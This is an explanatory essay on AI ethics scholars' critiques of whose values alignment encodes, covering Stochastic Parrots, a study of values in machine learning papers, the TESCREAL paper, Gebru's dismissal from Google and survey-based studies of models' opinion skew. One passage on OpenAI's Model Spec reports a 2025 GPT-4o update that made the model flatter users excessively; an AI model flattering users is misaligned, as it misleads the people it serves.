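# AI ethics scholars on whose values alignment encodes

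## Alignment, its critics and their three papers

Alignment is the work of making an AI system act as intended, or in accordance with chosen values. This definition leaves open who sets the intentions and chooses the values. AI ethics scholars, who study how AI affects people and who gains or loses from it, have raised that question for years. People who argue that developers build AI around the values and interests of a narrow group often cite three papers together: *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues; *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (posted in 2021, published in 2022), by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues; and *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), by Gebru and Torres. But the papers cover different subjects and use different kinds of evidence, and only *The TESCREAL bundle* is directly about AI safety.

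### What it means to align a model

In their paper *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) sort researchers' uses of the word "alignment" into three groups. Some researchers call a system aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks people give it. Others reserve the word for systems that do not create or worsen harmful social trends. A third group reserves it for future systems that do not pursue goals of their own against human interests.

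In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano deliberately defined alignment narrowly, calling an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he called this property "intent alignment". He wrote that getting an AI to try to do the right thing is "not the problem of figuring out which thing is right". An aligned AI might also look into that question and, like a human assistant, might get it wrong.

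An invented example shows how much this leaves out. A user asks a chatbot whether assisted dying is wrong. The company that runs it has instructed the model to describe the main positions and recommend none, and the model does so. An engineer who checks the answer against the instruction will find nothing wrong. But someone at the company decided whether assisted dying is an open question, whether the model should stay neutral on it, and which positions count as the main ones. The same model presumably does not give both sides on slavery. A bishop and a right-to-die campaigner could each object to those decisions, and making the model more obedient would not address either objection. An equally aligned model would defend the patient's right to choose if a different company told it to.

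Christiano's definition of alignment requires an operator, and a commercial chatbot has at least two candidates, the company and the user. They may disagree, for example when the user wants a straight answer and the company doesn't want the chatbot to give one. Whoever decides whose wishes come first is also making a choice about values.

### Who makes the choices

Developers train language models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. People decide where to collect that text and what to filter out. For GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, the developers trained a classifier to select the documents in a web crawl that were most similar to pages Reddit users had linked to. As Bender and colleagues recount, they then added Wikipedia and a collection of books. Such choices can affect what a model learns about a subject like assisted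 dying, even if the people making them have no opinion on it.

After that comes post-training, in which developers shape the model's behaviour by training it further on human ratings, examples of good answers or written principles. Raters mark which of the model's answers are better, and training makes answers like those more likely. Other people write the example answers, the raters' guidelines and the principles. Jha and colleagues trace one popular sense of "aligned" to work at this stage, OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, which described language models as not aligned with their users when the output was untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. Those are reasonable things to avoid, but somebody has to decide what counts as toxic and whom the model should help.

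In the assisted-dying example, the arguments and phrases in the model's answer come mostly from pretraining, and its careful neutrality comes mostly from post-training. A complaint about whose values the model reflects could be about the people who gathered the text, those who rated the answers or those who wrote the rules. These groups may be very different, and a remedy for one complaint may do nothing for the others.

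### The authors and the dispute at Google

Emily Bender is a computational linguist and professor at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who trained as an electrical engineer. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) describes how Gebru went from designing audio circuits at Apple to researching computer vision at Stanford, and then to co-leading Google's Ethical AI team. She was already well known for a paper showing that facial recognition systems made more mistakes on women and people of color.

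Abeba Birhane began in cognitive science and moved to auditing AI systems about halfway through her doctorate, according to the MacArthur Foundation. She is now an assistant professor of AI at Trinity College Dublin, where, according to RAI UK's *Dr Abeba Birhane*, she founded and leads the AI Accountability Lab. The philosopher Émile Torres coined the term TESCREAL with Gebru. Brennan credits them both in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay hostile to the term.

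Much of the fame of *Stochastic Parrots* comes from a dispute at Google before its publication. In late November 2020 Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, ordered Gebru to retract the paper or remove her own name and those of several team members. Google had already approved the paper internally, and the authors had submitted it to a conference. Simonite reports that Gebru's manager read her a list of objections but had orders not to give her the document. According to her notes, the unnamed critics complained that the paper treated its topics "casually" and portrayed the technology too bleakly.

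On December 1 Gebru told Kacholia she would remove her name from the paper if Google disclosed who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future work. Otherwise she would leave once she had time to prepare her team. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women at the Google Brain AI lab, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and telling colleagues to stop writing diversity documents that changed nothing. The next day Kacholia rejected the conditions and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing the message to the mailing list as conduct unfit for a Google manager.

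Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, gave the company's side in an email to staff, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed in full beside Gebru's. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that the paper ignored too much relevant research, especially newer work on making large models more efficient and less biased. Gebru had set conditions and said she would leave if Google did not meet them, so Dean wrote that Google accepted "her decision to resign".

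Gebru denied that she had resigned. In a tweet that Information Age reproduced, she said she had asked for "simple conditions" and meant to respond after her vacation. On the short notice, she wrote in her email to the mailing list that the draft had gone to more than 30 researchers for comment, and that a public relations and policy team had known about the project before she wrote the draft.

The two accounts agree that Gebru set conditions and offered to leave if Google refused them. But she offered to leave later, on a date still to be settled, and Kacholia told her in writing that her employment should end sooner, so "resigned" is a strained word for her departure. Dean's criticism of the paper is harder to judge from outside, but reporters did see the draft. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) counted 128 references and found that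 the draft mentioned efforts to shrink models and measure their bias, while arguing that these had not gone far enough. By December 15, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 outsiders had signed a petition against the dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had taken confidential documents out of the company. Bender's slides for a talk later that year, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, credit six collaborators, including Mitchell. The published paper lists four authors, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether".

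On December 2, 2021, a year to the day after her exit, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). DAIR's announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), presents it as a place for research rooted in communities and independent of the large technology companies. Foundations gave it an initial $3.7 million, according to The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru’s new lab challenge big tech’s control over AI research?* (2021). Gebru still runs the institute and is no less critical of the industry. She described her field as "corporate-driven and sloppy" in Satyanarayana's *Timnit Gebru* (2026), a short interview for *Scientific American*.

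All of this helps explain why so many people outside linguistics have heard of the paper, though it doesn't make the paper right or wrong. Bender said in Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* that the paper drew attention because Google had tied it to Gebru's firing, and that people who read it tended to wonder what the fuss was about.

### What each paper is about

In *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and colleagues reviewed existing studies to identify the risks of ever larger language models. Bender told UW News that it was the first exhaustive review of its kind. They concluded that researchers should first weigh the environmental impact and financial cost, and should collect only as much text as they can document, since text scraped from the web overrepresents the views of dominant groups.

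Birhane and colleagues annotated 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, sentence by sentence, to learn which values machine learning research advances. They concluded that researchers define the qualities they praise most, such as performance and efficiency, in ways that tend to favor those who already hold power.

Gebru and Torres ask why so many people in the field treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to do most or all intellectual tasks, as an unquestioned goal. They use historical evidence to link twentieth-century eugenics to a group of movements now popular in Silicon Valley, known by the acronym TESCREAL. They conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

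The 2021 paper is about large language models, the 2022 paper is about machine learning research, and neither is a critique of the alignment field. Bender and colleagues never discuss that field. They come closest late in the paper, when they recommend that researchers use design methods that help to identify "whose values are expressed and supported" by a technology. Birhane and colleagues' sample includes papers from 2008 and 2009, several years before the phrase "AI alignment" entered the literature (around 2016, according to Jha and colleagues).

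Later readers made the connection to alignment. Jha and colleagues cite *Stochastic Parrots* as an example of the concerns behind the socially minded sense of alignment, though they add that people with such concerns do not always use that word. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) discusses the findings of Birhane and colleagues and the question of whose values these are. Its subject is AI ethics, which is related to alignment but distinct from it.

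Readers can reasonably extend a paper beyond its subject if they supply the missing premise. Applying *Stochastic Parrots* to today's aligned models requires showing that the imbalance in the pretraining text survives post-training. To apply the 2022 paper to alignment research, a reader has to show that alignment researchers reward the same things as the machine learning researchers in the sample. Both premises may well be true, but they are factual claims that citing the original papers cannot settle.

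### Three claims that readers run together

A passage on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's web page about the 2024 paper, shows how easily the arguments merge. It quotes Ethan Zuckerman's warning in *Prospect* magazine that "whoever's worldview is embedded in ChatGPT" could have a lasting influence. In the same article, Zuckerman complains that the quarrel between people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up crowds out more important conversations. These are separate complaints, one about a product and the other about a public debate, and the 2022 paper adds a third distinct claim.

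One claim is that models reflect some people's views more than others'. Anyone with access to a finished model can test this, for instance by asking it survey questions and comparing its answers with those of different populations. Gebru still argues from the training text, saying in Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) that the internet "represents hegemonic views". The claim needs evidence about a model's outputs, and hers is about its training data. Intent alignment doesn't answer the criticism, because a model can faithfully follow its operator and still give most people's opinions too little weight. If anything, greater obedience makes it more important who controls the model.

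Another claim is that research rewards some values over others. The evidence for this is what researchers boast about, what reviewers accept and what colleagues cite. A field that prizes efficiency above everything else could still produce a model whose answers on assisted dying closely match public opinion, and researchers with admirable priorities could train a lopsided model because they had only lopsided text.

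The remaining claim is that talk of safety serves the interests of those who build AI. In the abstract of the 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres write that the movement to build AGI uses the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability". This could mean that executives talk about safety in order to escape scrutiny, or that sincere talk of safety happens to let them escape it. The first reading needs evidence of what people in the companies knew and wanted, and the second needs evidence of how rules, budgets and public attention shifted, and in whose favor.

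The dispute at Google bears on the claim only indirectly. It concerned a paper about costs and bias in a technology central to Google's business, and the objections Dean put on record were about scholarship and procedure. The episode makes it easier to believe that a company will protect its products from criticism, but it does not show a company invoking safety to do so. Even proof that AI companies profit from talk of safety would not settle whether the dangers they describe are real, since a company can also profit from a true warning.

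## Whose views language models learn and keep

Bender and colleagues point out that a collection of web pages can be enormous and still come mostly from one sort of person. They follow text from the people who write it to the dataset a model learns from, and argue that every stage favors a hegemonic viewpoint, meaning the outlook of a society's dominant groups, which is treated as the normal one.

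### From the web to the training set

Internet access is uneven, so young people and people in developed countries write more than their share of the web. Some sites also have more influence on training data than others. GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and those links later guided the choice of documents for GPT-3. A 2016 Pew survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia editors have found that between 8.8% and 15% are women or girls.

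Harassment drives some people off the big platforms. Bender and colleagues cite research by Jones on cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that sent them. Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages by following links, are less likely to reach the smaller sites that some of these people move to, because few other sites link to them. Bender and colleagues give the example of a community of older bloggers who write about age discrimination.

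Finally, developers filter what the crawler has collected. To make the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which was used to train a trillion-parameter model, they discarded every page containing any of about 400 listed words, most of them related to sex.

In an invented example, a gay man who left Twitter after months of abuse writes fondly on a small forum about being called a twink in his twenties. Few sites link to the forum, so the crawler may never reach it. If it does, the filter deletes the whole page, including everyone's replies, because "twink" is on its blocklist. The same filter keeps a post on a popular site that uses polite language to call gay men a danger to children, because that post contains no blocked words.

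The argument shows the direction of the skew better than its size. Its stages come from different datasets, and nobody had measured what GPT-3's own filter removed besides junk. The Reddit figures cover the age and sex, not the opinions, of the people who chose the links, and those people may not resemble the people who wrote the pages. Bender and colleagues also make the stronger claim that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in the training text than in the population. The nearest thing to a count in their paper is a finding by Gehman and colleagues, who identified 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data. This shows that such text got in, but a comparison with the population would also require a measure of how common those views are among people.

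### Value lock and the word "appropriate"

Even a perfectly balanced sample of text would become outdated. Bender and colleagues use "value-lock" for the risk that a model trained on past text perpetuates older attitudes after society has moved on. In their example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly. They also wrote and revised articles about earlier shootings, connecting them into one story. A model trained on the older text would presumably present the same deaths as unrelated incidents.

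The argument depends on the premise that even large corporations probably could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. That premise has not held up well, because companies now replace their models several times a year. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared European survey respondents with ten commercial models, including two versions of GPT-5 (5.2 and 5.5) and two of Claude Opus (4.6 and 4.7). A new version may not involve a new round of pretraining, but post-training can also change how a model talks about a subject. Bender and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, provided that somebody found suitable text and checked the result.

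Even if retraining is cheap, some of the concerns remain. Common Crawl, a web archive used to train GPT-3, already held eight years of pages in 2021, so a new model trained on it would still learn from a great deal of old text. Earlier models generated some of the newer text, and their associations can pass to later models through it. Retraining also cannot teach a model about a protest that newspapers ignored.

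Whoever updates a model has to decide which attitudes are out of date. Bender and colleagues point to the #MeToo movement, which changed what many people regard as acceptable sexual behavior, and to evidence that men and women judge online harassment differently. Software that scores messages as appropriate or inappropriate will therefore match only some people's judgments. Bender and colleagues call building it "necessarily political," even when the developers keep the old standard.

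This is right, but it covers less than it might seem to. The paper also mentions Perspective, an automated toxicity scorer that gave sentences higher scores merely because they named a marginalized group. People can agree that this is a mistake whatever their views on #MeToo.

### The claim about meaning

The phrase "stochastic parrot" belongs to a separate argument, about whether language models learn meaning. Bender and colleagues hold that a model learns only the form of language, because its training data contains no meanings, and that it works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to their probabilities. Gyges suggests in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that their paper should have been at least two papers, one raising valid ethical concerns and one making this claim, which Gyges considers irrelevant or wrong.

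The word "haphazardly" has been harder to defend since October 2026, when OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to a hard task. OpenAI also released a version for the proof checker Lean. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

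Defenders of the phrase "stochastic parrot" can still argue that manipulating form achieves the most in mathematics, and that a model has no intention to communicate. But that claim is much narrower than what people usually take the phrase to mean. According to the essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Margaret Mitchell, the other Ethical AI leader whom Google fired, now says that "AI systems" are not stochastic parrots.

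The argument about whose text gets sampled doesn't depend on whether language models understand what they read. A student who understood every book in a library stocked by one political party would still get a lopsided education. A clever student might notice which books were missing and allow for it, and perhaps a capable model can do the same. But the model would still need some idea of what a fair library contains, and it would have to get that idea from some source.

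### Goldberg's objections

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg wrote *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) when the final version of the paper appeared in January 2021. He told people to read the paper and said he agreed with most of it, but he had two complaints about its premises.

Goldberg thought "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" was wrong to focus on model size. He argued that a small model trained on bad text can be just as racist as a large one, and that people who hear that size is the danger may trust small models too much. Gebru answered on social media that "model size" was meant to include the size of the training data. Goldberg added that the paper shows only that a large dataset does not guarantee diversity, not that a large dataset is harmful.

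The best reply is the paper's own passage on "documentation debt". Once a dataset passes a certain size, nobody can go back and work out what it contains, so nobody can identify its gaps. This is an objection to size itself, or at least to datasets too large for the documentation budget.

Small datasets can also leave out minorities. A commenter on Goldberg's essay, romanwerpachowski, noted that a German credit dataset popular in fairness research has only 1,000 entries, while Germany has about 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority. A random sample of 1,000 people in Germany would include, on average, fewer than one Sorb. The commenter also warned that people who select text by hand bring their own biases.

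Goldberg's other complaint was that the paper takes a political position without admitting it. Developers can want a model to reflect "the data as it is" or the world as they think it should be. He thought the authors assumed the second goal, with a North American and left-leaning view of how the world should be, and never acknowledged that the first is also legitimate. For example, a model that has never seen a slur cannot recognize one, and a historian who trains a model on old texts wants the prejudices in those texts left in.

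A commenter called MadamePratolungo replied that the scraped web does not show the world as it is, either. GPT-3 associated Muslims with terrorism, which does not help anyone learn about some two billion people. Goldberg answered that he had meant only that data reflects data, and that the right choice depends on the use. He also conceded that current models probably do not reflect even their training text accurately, since they tend to exaggerate whatever is common in it. On the politics, he accepted that one could read the passage on harms as a list of things a careful user should know about, and said he would not object to it on that reading.

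Goldberg is right about the historian. But most people who use a chatbot want help or advice, and the companies that sell chatbots stopped trying to reflect the data as it is when they adopted post-training. His parenthetical question about who gets to decide which words and behaviors a model should avoid has lasted best.

### Comparing models with opinion surveys

To measure the opinions that language models express, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They recorded the probability each model gave to each option and compared those probabilities with the answers of the whole public and of 60 demographic groups.

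Their score for a question with N ordered options is 1 − W/(N − 1). W is the Wasserstein distance, the least shifting needed to turn one set of answers into the other, measured in steps along the scale. Suppose half the public answers "a great deal" and half "a fair amount" on a four-point scale, while the model puts all its probability on "a fair amount". Half the probability has to move one step, so the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. The final score is the average over all questions, and 1 is a perfect match.

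Each of the 60 groups resembled the country as a whole more closely than any of the models did. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

Santurkar and colleagues could also compare models that had only gone through pretraining with models that companies had tuned on human feedback. These are the scores for two of OpenAI's:

| Group of Americans | davinci (pretraining only) | text-davinci-003 (tuned on human feedback) |
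|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

Text-davinci-003's answers matched the opinions of all four groups less closely than the other model's did, partly because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and real populations are never that unanimous. But the drop was largest for poorer and very conservative people, and the order within each pair reversed. The gaps are small, and the companies described their models in too little detail to rule out other differences between the two. Still, the change looks much more like one skew replacing another than like a correction.

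The raters are an obvious possible cause. Santurkar and colleagues note that the people who rated answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT paper were predominantly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65, and Americans over 65 are among the groups whose views the models matched badly. But the models without any post-training also matched them badly, so raters cannot be the whole explanation. The crawler's failure to capture older bloggers may be part of it. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the untuned ones, so post-training evidently doesn't have to move a model toward the views of the rich and the liberal.

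Prompting models to speak for a particular group helped only a little. The researchers asked them to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. Most models moved closer to each group's views, but by similar amounts, so they still matched some groups better than others. The researchers also warn that models may behave differently in conversation than when choosing answers from a list.

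Later work looked beyond the United States. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) used the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. Tao and colleagues then compared five GPT models with representative national surveys. All five models' answers resembled those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries, according to a summary in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

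Wightman and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on differences within countries. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek 47 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each, and took each model's most frequent answer. Using only the questions that every model answered, they scored how close the models' answers were to those of each of 50,116 respondents in 30 countries.

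The models' views were closer to those of richer, more educated and less religious people. Closeness was scored from 0 to 1, and the gap between respondents who felt most and least comfortable on their household income was 0.0385. Muslims had the lowest scores of any social group, 0.035 below average. The largest gap was 0.0896, between Sweden and Bulgaria. Adjusting for each country's social makeup hardly changed the differences between countries.

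These results only partly fit what Bender and colleagues would expect. People who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority matched the models less closely than average. But women matched them slightly better than men did, and people on farms or in the countryside matched them better than city dwellers. If models got their opinions from the people who write the web, the heaviest internet users should match them well. They did, but so did people who spend little or no time online.

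The results on religion raise a harder problem. Several of the questions concern gender equality and same-sex couples, and Wightman and colleagues suspect that traditional views on these topics explain part of the gap. If so, moving a model closer to devout respondents would move it away from the man on the forum. An instruction to include marginalized groups doesn't specify whose views the model should reflect when those groups disagree.

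A high score does not necessarily mean that a model represents people well. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 0.745, but it tended to pick the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer. Checks by Wightman and colleagues suggest that such response patterns do not explain their main findings, though they may contribute to them.

The pattern across groups was similar for models from American, French and Chinese companies, which is odd if each company's raters and rules determine that pattern. The cause could be shared web text or similar post-training, and a study of finished products cannot separate the two. The 2023 comparison remains the more direct evidence that post-training changes whose views a model reflects.

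### Values that a company writes down

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose changes, that dozens have written parts of the text, and that staff from several departments approve the final version. It also credits many changes to public feedback. The company says that deciding what "helpful and safe" means is "inherently value-laden" and that a more intelligent model would not settle the matter.

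In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Spec, the model should write the plan, and opening with ethical questions counts as a violation. A lung specialist might well prefer that the model raise those questions. OpenAI has reasons for its choice, chiefly respect for the user's freedom, but it is still the kind of choice that Bender and colleagues said nobody could avoid.

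On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side. Most rules are defaults that users and developers can change. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's new warning that a model substitutes its own judgment for a person's when it privately decides what they "really" want. He also regrets that OpenAI cut sections on loving humanity and being curious as if they were matters of style.

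The defaults address part of the complaint about company values, because users can change them. Someone who wants an argument for assisted dying, rather than a survey of positions, can ask for one. But most people never change a default, and no user can change the firm limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

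The Spec also describes what OpenAI wants its models to do, which can differ from what they actually do. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, against the company's rules. OpenAI says that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version of the Spec. Anyone who wants to know whose views a model expresses therefore has to test the model.

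OpenAI's Model Spec helps show the opposite danger to value lock, since attitudes that might once have stayed fixed in old text can now change whenever one company edits a document. OpenAI first published the Spec in May 2024 and revised it in February and April 2025, and again this October. The company has asked the public where it disagrees with the balance in the latest version, and its staff will decide what to do with the answers.

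## The values that machine learning and alignment papers reward

Researchers have already decided which properties of a model are worth improving by the time a company writes rules for a chatbot. Birhane and colleagues tried to identify those properties from what researchers write to win other researchers' approval. They used a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a value is a property that people consider desirable in a certain kind of thing, such as speed in an antelope. By this definition, a paper that recommends a method because it is fast encodes speed as a value, regardless of what its authors privately care about.

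### How the team read 100 papers

Six researchers studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They annotated by hand more than 3,500 sentences from the papers' abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier work and added other values as they found them, eventually checking every sentence for 75. They then combined some that overlap, such as accuracy and performance, and reported 59 values that the papers promote. They also graded each paper on two four-point scales, one for how well it ties the work to a need in society and one for how fully it discusses possible harm.

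Two people annotated 40 of the papers, and their labels matched 87% of the time. This figure overstates their agreement because most values are absent from most sentences, and two people who both leave a box empty count as agreeing. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For example, if two annotators each tick a value in 10% of sentences, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 90% of the time, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

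The team measured annotators' agreement on the values in each paper with a "fuzzy" kappa, which allows one paper to hold several values. The result was 0.45, which they call moderate. For the societal need and harm scales, they used weighted kappas, which penalize small disagreements less than large ones. These were 0.60 for societal need and 0.79 for harm, which they call substantial. Only two of the 100 papers mention harm, so the 0.79 probably depends on very few papers. Annotators largely agreed on which values were most common, so the study is more reliable about the ranking of values than about whether a given paper holds a given value.

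Some figures differ between versions of the study. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* quotes the 2021 preprint, in which 87% of papers valued performance. The figure in the published version is 96%, probably because that version counts accuracy and state-of-the-art results as performance. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's thesis, gives a kappa of 0.61, but for a different version of the statistic.

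### What the papers praise and leave out

After performance, the most common values are generalization, meaning that a model works on new data or tasks (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). None of the papers mentions autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the team looked for such ethical values.

In 68% of the papers, the authors don't mention a societal need. In another 17% they name one without explaining how the work would meet it, in 11% they give some explanation, and in 4% they give a rigorous one. The authors don't mention possible harm in 98% of the papers, including those on face-swapping and on identifying people in images.

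The 98% figure counts all papers that don't discuss harms equally, but the omission is much worse in the face-swapping paper than in some others. For example, another paper in the sample describes fast ways to project a vector onto a geometric shape called the ℓ1-ball, and it is hard to say what harm it should have discussed.

### From praising efficiency to centralizing power

Birhane and colleagues also claim that researchers define their main values in ways that centralize power, meaning that the definitions disproportionately benefit and empower the already powerful while neglecting the least advantaged. Counting how often papers praise a value cannot establish this, so they argue it separately for each value.

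Their argument about performance is strong. Researchers usually measure it as the share of correct answers, with every test case counted equally. Suppose 95% of the faces in a test set belong to one group and 5% to another. A system that is right 98% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second scores 96.1% overall. A system that is right 96% of the time on both scores 96.0%, so the less fair system ranks higher. This definition of performance therefore disadvantages the smaller group, and the team found no discussion of alternatives in the papers.

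Birhane and colleagues found that 84% of the papers they analyzed value efficiency, mostly as a way to scale up, as in a system that "scales to thousands of machines". Only 15% of the papers that value efficiency also value needing few resources, and none offers evidence that efficiency helps poorer communities or reduces the use of hardware, data or energy. They argue that efficiency used in this way encourages the most powerful organizations to build even bigger models, which others can neither afford to run nor compete with. They compare this to Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it.

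The 15% is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts only the label "requires few resources". The team grouped its separate labels for low cost, memory efficiency and label efficiency (needing fewer hand-labelled examples) under efficiency, so a paper that praises a method's low cost could count towards the 84% but not the 15%.

The study's annotations support the claim that researchers rarely present efficiency as a help to people with few resources. Finding out whether efficiency leaves those people further behind requires evidence from outside the papers about who can buy computers and what they do with them. If a new method halves the cost of training, a university may be able to train a model it could not afford before, and a large company can train one twice as big. The university gains even if the company stays as far ahead. One of the study's examples is an image model that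 beats a rival while using 8.4 times fewer parameters, which should make it easier for a small laboratory to run.

The team also recorded who wrote and paid for the papers. They used one measure for authors' employers and a wider one for ties of any kind, which includes funding:

| Share of the sampled papers | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| With an author from any company | 24% | 55% |
| With an author from a big technology company | 13% | 47% |
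| With an author or funding from any company | 45% | 79% |
| With an author or funding from a big technology company | 21% | 66% |

Company authorship and big-tech ties are different measures, but the introduction to Birhane and colleagues' paper presents the rise in the first (24% to 55%) and the rise in the second (21% to 66%) as if they were the same. Both increases are large, but Birhane and colleagues say only that the trend is "consistent with" values that centralize power. Their main counts pool all four years, so they do not show whether the values changed as company involvement grew. A rough automated count in their appendix suggests that talk of performance at NeurIPS has grown gradually since 1987.

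### Objections, replies and later studies

The team deliberately chose the most cited papers, which are not typical, because influential work reflects and shapes what a field admires. They wanted depth rather than a statistical estimate for all of machine learning. They also tried automatic classifiers on every NeurIPS and ICML paper from 2008 to 2020 and found a broadly similar ranking of values, but most of those classifiers performed badly, and the team tells readers to be highly skeptical of the result.

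Another objection is that the labels are a matter of interpretation. Birhane and colleagues accept that other researchers might choose somewhat different labels. They reply that the top values are so common that others following the same approach would probably find them too, and they have published every annotation for anyone to check. This defends the counts well but the claim about power less well, because the team reported no measure of agreement on whether a value, as researchers define it, favors the powerful.

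Conference papers are also short, so a researcher who worries about surveillance may not spend half a page on it. The team considers the page limit an advantage because it forces authors to choose what to emphasize. That is reasonable for studying what the field rewards, but it doesn't show that individual researchers don't care about what they leave out.

The most serious objection to the 98% figure is that it describes papers written before NeurIPS introduced its current checklist, so nobody should quote it as the current rate. The checklist includes a question on whether a paper discusses negative societal impacts. The copy in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) has instructions for authors who answer "no" or "not applicable" to explain why, along with a note that the conference expects many papers to be foundational. The question does not guarantee that a paper will discuss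 negative impacts. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026), for example, answers "not applicable" and explains that its method is a tool for understanding neural networks.

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, by Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), comes closest to a replication. They identified ten values by hand, then used word lists to search for them in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Authors in AI fields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, much as in the earlier study. Efficiency was more characteristic of fields such as computer architecture and operating systems. Abstracts leave little room for discussing harm, and Jiang and colleagues did not test the claim about power. Malhotra's *Examining Axiological Assumptions in Machine Learning Publications* describes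 a similar study of 100 papers, but its percentages for societal need and harm and its main agreement figures are identical to those of Birhane and colleagues, so it does not count as independent evidence.

### Whether alignment papers say whose values they mean

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) came closest to sampling alignment research itself in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. Birhane is one of its six authors. The team collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential papers, including the one on InstructGPT. They kept the 94 that discuss value alignment more than in passing and answered 13 questions about each.

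Of the 94 papers, 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values. Preferences serve as a stand-in for values in 82%, typically by asking a person or another model which of two answers is better, and 91% do not name any group whose values the model should follow. The InstructGPT paper is more explicit than most, stating that the model was aligned to the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers".

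These percentages are rough. Smart and colleagues report around 85% agreement between annotators overall, but their figures for individual questions range from 51% to 89%, with a simple average of about 70%. On whether a paper defines value, annotators agreed 75% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.22. The finding about preferences is more reliable, with 86% agreement and a kappa of 0.47, but it partly reflects the sample, since three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. Alignment researchers who inspect models' internal workings, for example, may rarely cite those papers or use the word "values".

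The study did not count what alignment researchers praise, so it does not show that they share the values of the 2022 sample. But one of its observations is close to the earlier argument about efficiency. Several groups of researchers justify replacing human raters with AI models by saying that people are slow and expensive. Replacing the raters saves money, but it also removes the people whose values the model is supposed to learn.

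### Separating the technique from the choice of values

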